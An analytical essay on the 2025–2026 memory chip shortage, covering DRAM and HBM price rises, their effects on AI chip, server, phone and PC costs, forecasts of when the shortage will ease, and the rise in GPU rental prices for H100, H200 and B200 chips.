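Memory prices began rising in the spring of 2025. A standard eight-gigabit chip for personal computers reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth monthly rise in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), published in early September, had predicted that prices would peak late that year and then fall as new capacity came into use.

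Less than two months later, TrendForce (2025) had changed its forecast and expected the shortage to continue through 2026, because cloud companies were fitting much more memory into each server. It expected the number of servers shipped to grow by only about 4%. SK hynix announced the same month that it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*.

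Memory prices rose fastest in early 2026. On 2 February, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 55–60% to 90–95%. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in March that makers could not respond by installing more equipment because they were short of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where the equipment stands.

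The table shows TrendForce's price forecasts alongside memory makers' revenue. The 2025 revenue figures also come from TrendForce, as reported in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and Evertiq (2026).

| Quarter | DRAM revenue (billions of dollars) | Forecast change in conventional DRAM contract prices |
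|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 27.0 | −13% to −8% |
| Q3 2025 | 41.4 | – |
| Q4 2025 | 53.6 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 97 | +90% to +95% |
| Q2 2026 | 154.7 | +58% to +63% |
| Q3 2026 | just under 200 | +13% to +18% |
| Q4 2026 | – | +10% to +15% |

In the second quarter of 2026, memory makers gave most of their extra capacity to server memory and shipped only modestly more in total, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Price rises then became smaller because computer and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). TrendForce forecast even smaller rises for the fourth quarter in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

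The midpoints of the price forecasts for the first three quarters of 2026 compound to a 3.6-fold increase (1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155). Revenue rose 3.7-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so little of that growth can have come from selling more memory.

Counterpoint, another research firm, reached a similar result for the full year. It estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments, measured in bits, were up by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per bit therefore rose by a factor of

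4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5.

Counterpoint's analyst gave the 4% as growth "in the quarter", and may have meant growth since the second quarter. If so, shipments probably grew by more than 4% over the year. Growth of 15%, for example, would put the rise in revenue per bit at 4.1-fold. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a compilation of industry reports written by Anthropic's model Claude, says the market research firm IDC estimates that memory costs rose by about 350% in a year. That is also a factor of 4.5, which supports the higher figure.

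Buyers were thus spending almost five times as much for 4% more memory. At the elasticity of 0.2 from the earlier examples, a 4.5-fold rise in price reduces the amount of memory people buy by about a quarter (4.5^−0.2 ≈ 0.74). For purchases to rise by 4% instead, demand at the old price must have grown by about 40%. At an elasticity of 0.5, it must have more than doubled.

### Factory space for HBM and server memory

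A memory factory can process only so many silicon wafers a month. Rojas cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, while Tom's Hardware puts the ratio at roughly four. HBM takes more because the chips in a stack need room for the vertical connections between them, and because one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If a stack has twelve chips and each has a 98% chance of being free of defects and properly joined, only 78% of the stacks will work.

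Suppose a maker that produces only ordinary DRAM moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM. Its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte, the maker gets back only a third of the lost gigabytes as HBM, so its total output falls by 6.7%. If every maker did this and nothing else changed, the supply of ordinary DRAM would fall by 10%. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, its price would rise by 69%.

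Memory makers had good reason to switch production to HBM in 2025. In the second quarter, the main type of HBM still cost more than four times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce. If a gigabyte of HBM took three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, a wafer of HBM brought in at least a third more revenue.

The advantage then disappeared, because makers sell HBM on annual contracts while the price of ordinary DRAM was rising every quarter. Samsung and SK hynix had raised their HBM prices for 2026 by almost 20%, far less than the rise in ordinary DRAM prices. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules in the first quarter. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM sells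 for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM but costs about three times as much to make.

The switch to HBM cannot explain the whole shortage. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled while total DRAM revenue rose 4.7-fold, so HBM's share must have fallen by more than half. Counterpoint attributes the demand for conventional DRAM to AI agents, which run partly on general-purpose servers with CPUs and standard DDR5. TrendForce (2026) adds that agents' repeated requests to a model increase the memory needed to store intermediate results. Cloud companies were therefore bidding for the same kinds of chips that go into laptops and phones, as well as for the factory space.

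HBM prices are likely to catch up in 2027. TrendForce forecast in June that HBM contract prices would rise severalfold (NewMaxx, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026). In November it put the price of HBM4, the newest generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Nvidia's Rubin chip carries up to 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits, so its memory would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

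### What dearer HBM adds to the price of an AI chip

During 2025, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, as the main limit on AI chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of the year. They were putting more of it in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200.

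Epoch AI estimates the cost of each chip's components and multiplies it by the number of chips produced. HBM made up 52% of component costs in the first quarter of 2024 and 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The 63% figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if the cost estimates for HBM and the other parts are wrong in opposite directions.

The four companies' spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. At slightly over half the 2024 total, HBM would have cost them about $12 billion that year and, with the increase, about $32 billion in 2025. Buyers paid roughly $196 billion for AI chips in 2025, so HBM made up about 16% of the purchase price (32 / 196).

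This percentage is rough because the two datasets cover different chips. The component data leave out designers such as Huawei, Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI also counts a component when a designer uses it, even if the finished chip is still in a warehouse. The $196 billion covers chips that buyers acquired during the year, from a separate list of 24 models.

How much of a rise in HBM prices reaches the buyer depends on how the seller sets its margin. A seller that keeps the same dollar profit per chip adds only the extra cost, while one that keeps its profit at a fixed percentage of the price has to raise that price in proportion to its costs. In 2025, components made up about 27% of the purchase price, and HBM made up about 62% of component costs, which gives the following increases.

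| Rise in HBM's price | Chip price, profit fixed in dollars | Chip price, profit fixed as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +8% | +31% |
| 100% (doubles) | +16% | +62% |
| 200% (triples) | +33% | +123% |

The performance per dollar of new chips improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that trend would otherwise continue for a year but HBM doubled in price, the result would depend on how sellers set their prices. Adding only the extra cost would make chips 16% more expensive than they would otherwise be, and performance per dollar would still improve by 28% (1.49 / 1.16). If sellers kept the same percentage margins, performance per dollar would fall by 8%.

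Nvidia has reportedly chosen a price increase close to the smaller one. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had told large customers to expect prices for Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems shipping from early 2027 to rise, in many cases by more than 15%. The size of each increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory. These systems also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM, so the match with the 16% in the table is partly a coincidence.

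If HBM's price doubled, an increase of that size would probably not be enough for Nvidia to meet its own profit target. If Nvidia only passed on the added cost, its gross margin would fall from about 73% to about 63%. To reach its target of 72–73%, Nvidia would need its memory costs to rise much less than TrendForce expects, or would have to raise prices by considerably more than 15% on some systems.

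### Servers and data centres

The shortage has affected ordinary servers more than AI servers, because memory can make up more of their cost. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026, server makers were raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts. The cost of some CPU servers with a lot of memory had tripled. A 4.5-fold rise in memory prices would alone triple a server's cost if memory had originally made up 57% of it. Financial firms were still paying because they considered the computing worth the price.

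Higher memory prices have also inflated the cloud companies' capital expenditure. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise by 98% in 2026 and by a further 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash would account for 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The table converts these estimates to an index, with total capital expenditure in 2025 set to 100.

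| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | 198 | 297 |
| DRAM and flash | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

If these figures are right, memory spending would rise by more than total spending in 2027, and spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by about 9%. That seems unlikely while the same companies are expanding their data centres, so the 68% is probably too high. Morgan Stanley forecast that memory would make up more than half of global cloud capital expenditure in 2027, in a report linked from 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

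The estimate for 2026 is more plausible. Applied to the $436 billion that hyperscalers invested in 2025, it implies that they will spend about $400 billion on memory in 2026. That is a little under half of the $837 billion in worldwide memory revenue that Gartner (2026) forecasts for the year.

Much of the growth in this spending would go to higher memory prices. Gartner expects memory revenue to rise 3.8-fold in 2026. If prices account for a factor of 3.5, the cloud companies' 93 units of memory spending would buy only as much memory as 27 units did in 2025. Adding the 105 units they spend on everything else, their total purchases would come to 132 units at 2025 prices. Their spending would nearly double, but they would get only about a third more equipment and buildings.

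The official American price index for computers shows a much smaller shock. It rose 5% in the year to early 2026 and was rising at an annual rate of 13% by the third quarter. Delay probably explains some of the gap, because server makers were still working through old stocks and fixed-price contracts when memory prices doubled in early 2026, and the increases that Ferreira and Bloomberg describe came later. But an index for a product whose largest single cost had more than tripled should have risen much further by the autumn. Either memory is a smaller part of what American businesses buy than TrendForce's figures suggest, or the index has missed much of the increase.

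### Phones and personal computers

Memory usually makes up 10% to 15% of a phone's or laptop's component costs, according to TrendForce figures published by DRAMeXchange. A 4.5-fold rise in its price would raise the total cost of the parts by 35% to 53%. According to Hetzscholdt, Counterpoint found that smartphone retail prices had risen 15% worldwide in 2026 and 21% in India, the largest rise in any market.

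Components are only part of a phone's retail price, and makers can also reduce the amount of memory or accept lower profits. Makers of the cheapest products could do neither. I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* reports that in some low-cost consumer electronics, the memory had come to cost more than the product's selling price.

Forecasters badly underestimated the shortage's effect on sales. TrendForce first cut its 2026 forecast for smartphone production from slight growth to a 2% fall, and its forecast for notebooks from 1.7% growth to a 2.4% fall. IDC then lowered its smartphone forecast three times, according to Hetzscholdt.

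| Date of IDC's forecast | Change in smartphone shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% |
| February 2026 | −12.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% |

Even the August forecast may prove too high. In the third quarter, IDC counted 22% fewer smartphones and 20% fewer PCs than a year earlier, and it expects smartphone shipments to fall another 2.9% in 2027. IDC analyst Nabila Popal said in February that phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical", even after memory prices stabilised.

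If 22% fewer phones sold at prices 15% higher, consumers spent about 10% less on phones (0.78 × 1.15 ≈ 0.90). The price of a given phone may have risen by less, because the average price also goes up when the cheapest models disappear. But spending on phones fell while spending on memory rose. At Samsung, which sells both, the chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, while the division that makes phones and televisions lost 0.8 trillion.

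Shoppers who bought memory separately saw the most volatile prices. In the spring of 2026, TrendForce reported sharp falls in the retail price of DDR5 kits in the United States, Europe and China. PC Gamer found little sign of a downward trend on Amazon, where the price of one 32-gigabyte kit had mostly ranged from about $515 to $657 since February. TrendForce judged that the dip was a short-term adjustment by consumers, because contract prices had held firm. Prices did rise later, and by November an index of German DDR5 prices was six times its July 2025 level.

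Some price increases take the form of lower specifications at the same price. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a laptop that keeps its price while its storage shrinks from one terabyte to 512 gigabytes. A statistical office that adjusts for quality would record this as a price increase, but a buyer who compared only this year's and last year's prices would miss it.

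### A cycle or a lasting scarcity

Price growth slowed in late 2026, and forecasters disagree about whether prices will now fall. New factories ended earlier memory booms, and TrendForce expects them to end this one too. In its main forecast, dated 27 November, conventional DRAM prices rise more slowly each quarter, could level off in the second half of 2027, and fall across all products from the first quarter of 2028. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects supply to grow strongly from 2026 to 2028, as makers add capacity and shrink their memory cells, and growth in server shipments to slow in 2028.

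In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices would fall from the fourth quarter of 2027. Server makers would cut their orders further, and companies throughout the supply chain would run down their inventories. Smaller AI cloud companies might also invest less, and the United States might tighten its export rules again.

Other analysts expect a similar turn. The consultancy Sigmaintell thinks the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027, though it expects the market to keep growing until a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Investors were already worried in July that record spending on data centres could end in oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

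The makers expect the shortage to last much longer. According to Hetzscholdt, SK hynix says demand will exceed supply through 2030, and Micron says supply will tighten through 2028. SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Micron has 26 such agreements, which cover 35% of its revenue through 2030.

Long-term agreements leave less memory for buyers without them. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected these agreements to worsen the imbalance between supply and demand in 2027. Industry sources predicted in October that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, according to Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*. Since TrendForce expects total output to grow, the sources were probably referring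 to the memory available to buyers without long-term agreements.

The two sides also disagree about when new factories will increase supply. TrendForce expects them to add little production before the second half of 2027, according to DRAMeXchange. The consultancy Deloitte, which Rojas cites, expects no meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030. Deloitte's date is hard to reconcile with memory makers' plans, because new factories by Micron in Idaho and SK hynix in Yongin, South Korea, should start adding capacity from mid-2027.

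Memory makers have an interest in forecasting a long shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign agreements with minimum prices and advance payments. The forecasts may still be right, but the agreements are evidence of what customers feared when they signed, and demand can weaken before a contract ends. In the 1980s, buyers could usually renegotiate when the market fell. Minimum prices and advance payments should make this harder now, though they haven't yet been tested in a glut.

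Demand was first tested in the autumn of 2026, when some Chinese cloud companies cut the server DRAM they planned to buy outside their long-term agreements. North American companies quickly took up much of it. Chinese companies also cut their orders for flash storage, but North American orders did not fill that gap, and GeekRadar reports that TrendForce expects flash contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. DRAM demand was still strong enough to absorb cuts by some large customers, which makes a collapse in early 2027 unlikely but is little help in predicting 2028.

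TrendForce's past forecasts are a reason for caution about any date for when the shortage will ease. It predicted falling prices in early 2026, but the largest quarterly rise in its series followed. On 6 November 2026 it expected price rises to speed up in the first quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar. Twelve days later it forecast that they would slow to 5–10%, and on 25 November it cut its revenue forecast for the year. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts the new outlook with the makers' statements, but that outlook is less than a month old.

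Even the lower forecast puts DRAM revenue in 2027 at $1.15 trillion, 69% more than in 2026. Revenue can grow this much even if prices rise more slowly, because prices at the end of 2026 are already far above that year's average. If prices rise by 7.5% and 5.5% in the first two quarters of 2027 and then stay flat, they end the year only 13% higher than they started, but the 2027 average is about 43% above the 2026 average. Shipments would then have to grow by about 18% for revenue to reach the forecast.

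Memory could remain expensive even if prices fall in 2028. In the main scenario of GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu, the price of DRAM modules falls from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. Counterpoint put the price before the shortage at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, or $1.60 to $2.40 per gigabyte, so buyers would still pay at least three times as much.

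## Why renting AI chips became dearer in 2026

Nvidia had made most of the world's H100s before memory became expensive, so the shortage didn't raise what their owners had paid for them. But the price of a one-year H100 rental contract, which had fallen from about $3 an hour in late 2023 to $1.70 by October 2025, rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

### The H100's rent since 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. One is its survey of one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the other, a composite of that survey and hourly prices from large clouds, smaller clouds and marketplaces. The contract ranges in the table cover the middle half of the surveyed prices.

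| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

Until late 2025, cloud companies had plenty of chips and cut prices to keep them busy. Demand for the H100 then held firm, although most people in the market had expected its rents to drop further once Blackwell chips arrived, and financial analysts had criticised companies that spread a chip's cost over six years. Contract prices passed $2 in late January 2026, and soon afterwards half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 Hopper chips had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or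 three years earlier.

The April range was close to that of spring 2024. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals at smaller clouds was $2.74 an hour, up 4.6% in a month, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index and the SemiAnalysis survey cover different sets of deals, so comparing them does not reliably show how much prices have risen since April.

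### Why the indexes disagree

Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' contract price rose by 38% while its composite fell by 1%. The composite gives more weight to the largest cloud providers, which change their prices less often. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while smaller competitors cut theirs.

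List prices also may not reflect a shortage. On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour every month from October to January, and from February they were sold out. The share of chips in use is therefore a better early sign of demand than the on-demand price.

Advertised prices may also be higher than what customers pay. The median advertised H100 rate in mid-October was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 in the index of completed rentals. That index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers can often negotiate discounts.

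Carmen Li, the founder of Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rental prices at smaller clouds had risen 15% to 20% since January for the A100, H100 and B200 alike. Other sources found much larger increases for the newest chips.

### Larger rises for the H200 and B200

Ornn, a data firm that builds its rent index from completed deals, recorded the steepest increases. The spring figures in the table come from Tunguz, who gives the B200's rent and its premium over the H200's. The November figures are Ornn's, as reported by SpaceX资讯 (2026) in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

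| Chip | Early March 2026 | Late April | Late November | Rise since March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $2.03 | $3.15 | $6.53 | 3.2-fold |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | $9.07 | 3.9-fold |

These are spot prices. As in the memory market, customers with long contracts take most of the supply, and spot buyers compete for what is left. Spot prices also varied widely between clouds. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, several times Ornn's figure.

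The H200 rented for $6.53 in November, while the H100 had rented for $2.74 in October. The hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The two readings are more than five weeks apart and may come from different publishers, so changes within one index are much better evidence of how rental prices changed than differences between indexes.

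### What sets a rent

In the short run the number of chips is fixed, so the rent depends on what the last customer to get one will pay. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 chips. One group of customers wants 900 and would pay up to $8 an hour per chip, while a second group wants 200 and would pay up to $3. The second group gets the remaining 100 chips, so the rent can't be more than $3. If the first group's needs then grow by a fifth, to 1,080 chips, it can outbid the second group for all 1,000, and the rent can rise to $8 even though the cloud's costs haven't changed.

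In the long run, high rents attract new chips until the rent only just covers the cost of adding one. If the owner borrows the purchase price P at an interest rate r and repays it in equal instalments over T years, after which the chip is worth nothing, then

hourly rent = P × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / rented hours per year + running costs per hour.

Suppose a new chip and its share of the server and network cost $50,000, customers rent it for 7,000 hours a year, and power, buildings and staff cost 60 cents an hour. The table shows the rent the owner needs.

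| Case | Rent needed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7% interest, five years of use | $2.34 | – |
| Equipment costs 20% more | $2.69 | +15% |
| Interest at 15% | $2.73 | +17% |
| Both | $3.16 | +35% |
| 7% interest, three years of use | $3.32 | +42% |

All of these changes are far smaller than a fourfold rise. In November, AI server makers were demanding price increases of up to 45%. Even if equipment cost 45% more, the rent needed to cover costs would rise by only about a third. Higher costs could explain much of the 38% rise in H100 contract prices, if renters expected to pay about a third more for a new chip instead. The much larger increases for the H200 and B200 must come mostly from scarcity.

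### Performance per rental dollar

Using Ornn's rents and 8-bit arithmetic for both chips lets us separate the rise in rents from the improvement between generations. The H200 can stand in for the H100 because both have a peak speed of about 1,980 trillion operations a second. A B200 peaks at about 4,500 trillion. Multiplying a chip's peak speed by 3,600 seconds and dividing by its hourly rent gives how many operations a dollar buys.

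| Operations per dollar (quintillions) | Early March 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | −69% |
| B200 | 7.0 | 1.8 | −75% |
| B200 compared with H200 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | |

The B200 was a better buy than the older H200 in both March and November. But rents rose so much between those months that a customer who rented an H200 in March and moved to a B200 in November got only about half as many operations per dollar as before. At March rents, the move would have doubled the operations per dollar.

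Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares the H100 and B200 by the cost of producing tokens instead of by peak speed. At spot rents on 1 September, a million output tokens from the open model Llama 2 70B cost 26 cents on a fully used H100 and 16 cents on a B200. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the costs were 27 and 15 cents. The B200 therefore produced 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens per dollar.

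### The value of older chips

The A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, also became more expensive to rent. Between March and September 2026, its spot price in Ornn's index rose by 20%. The on-demand capacity that providers listed grew by 13%, and the share in use rose from 74% to 90%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity (1.13 × 0.90 / 0.74) at a higher price, which points to stronger demand rather than a loss of supply.

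An old chip can keep earning money if it suits the work. On gpt-oss-120b, which uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, a fully used A100 produced a million tokens for 12 cents, less than half the H100's cost. The two measurements used different software setups, so the exact gap is uncertain. On Llama 2 70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, Ornn estimates that the A100 cost slightly more per token than the H100. Ornn does not establish that demand for open models raised the A100's rent.

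Renters may also choose an A100 because newer chips are unavailable or have become more expensive. Either would raise the A100's rent, even though its memory was made before the shortage. Owners can also sell their old chips, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported on a new resale market in July. When rents rise, a used chip becomes more valuable because it can earn more over its remaining life, and owners have less reason to retire it.

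### Demand, memory and credit

Strong demand is the best-supported explanation for the rise in rents. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Rents rose despite that 61% increase, so demand must have grown even faster. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. It also reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) links the shortage to outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI.

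Tunguz also found that B200 rental prices tended to jump around the time developers released major AI models. This is weaker evidence, because releases are so frequent that many price rises would fall near one by chance.

Expensive memory raised rental prices mainly by slowing the arrival of new chips. In early 2026, makers of AI servers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable. The timing fits, since H100 contract prices rose fastest in February and March, just after memory prices jumped. But demand for H100s began to strengthen in late 2025, and chip shipments kept growing despite the memory shortage, so memory probably made the rise steeper rather than starting it.

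Credit affected who got the chips. SemiAnalysis found that large AI laboratories and hyperscalers could borrow more easily than other buyers and had reserved almost all new capacity in five-year deals, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, buyers signed few leases of under three years, which distorted the prices of these shorter leases.

Borrowing costs differ greatly even within one company. The cloud company CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt, because customers with top credit ratings have already signed contracts for the capacity. Buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). SemiAnalysis says most banks still know little about the economics of AI chips and lend only when a customer or guarantor has a strong credit rating. A cloud that wants to serve startups on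 one-year leases has no such customer or guarantor.

This helps explain why short leases became so expensive, but not why chips were scarce across the whole market. The chips in five-year deals were in use, and the large laboratories that wanted them would have competed for them under shorter leases too.

### Falling rents in November

Rents for some of the newest chips fell in the autumn. By late November, Ornn's price for the B300 was 24% below its mid-October peak, and its prices for the H200 and B200 were 16% and 9% below their peaks from earlier in November. SemiAnalysis' contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% that month, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rental prices for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to 28 November.

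SpaceX, which rents out chips in its AI data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what it charges large customers such as Anthropic and Google, so small customers no longer pay a scarcity premium.

SemiAnalysis attributes the lower contract prices to new supply, not weaker demand. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, that is enough for about 290,000 chips. New American export rules have also freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting.

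Demand may also have weakened in places. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that some AI startups were quietly looking for customers to rent their servers, and its *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says that only deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer are getting cheaper, while large, tightly connected clusters are still getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out chips, but the company is also trying to rent GB300s from others for immediate use, which suggests that it really is short of them.

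### Has the downward trend reversed?

Rents on existing chips rose for much of 2026, but the rise seems to have undone only part of the earlier fall in the cost of computing. At Ornn's November rent, an 8-bit operation on the newer B200 cost about 40% more than on an H100 in October 2025, but about 40% less than on an H100 in the second half of 2023. The 2023 figure uses SemiAnalysis' composite, and the two indexes differ in method, so these percentages are rough.

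Prices for long leases also imply that rents will fall. In August 2026, Ornn put the hourly price of a three-year B200 lease at 69% of the one-month price, and that of a five-year lease at 54%. For both to hold, the last two years must cost only about 31% of the one-month price:

(3 × 69% + 2 × 31%) / 5 ≈ 54%.

The B200's spot rent was about $6.10 in late August, so 31% of it would be about $1.90, below the rent in early March. Ornn's analysts estimate these long-lease prices, and nobody has to trade at them. The estimates also imply that rent for the A100, which has already lost most of its value, will fall much less in percentage terms, with the last two years at 74% of the one-month price.

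There is no sign yet of H200 rents returning to their early 2026 level. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That is 23% below Ornn's November price, but still about two and a half times the rent in early March.
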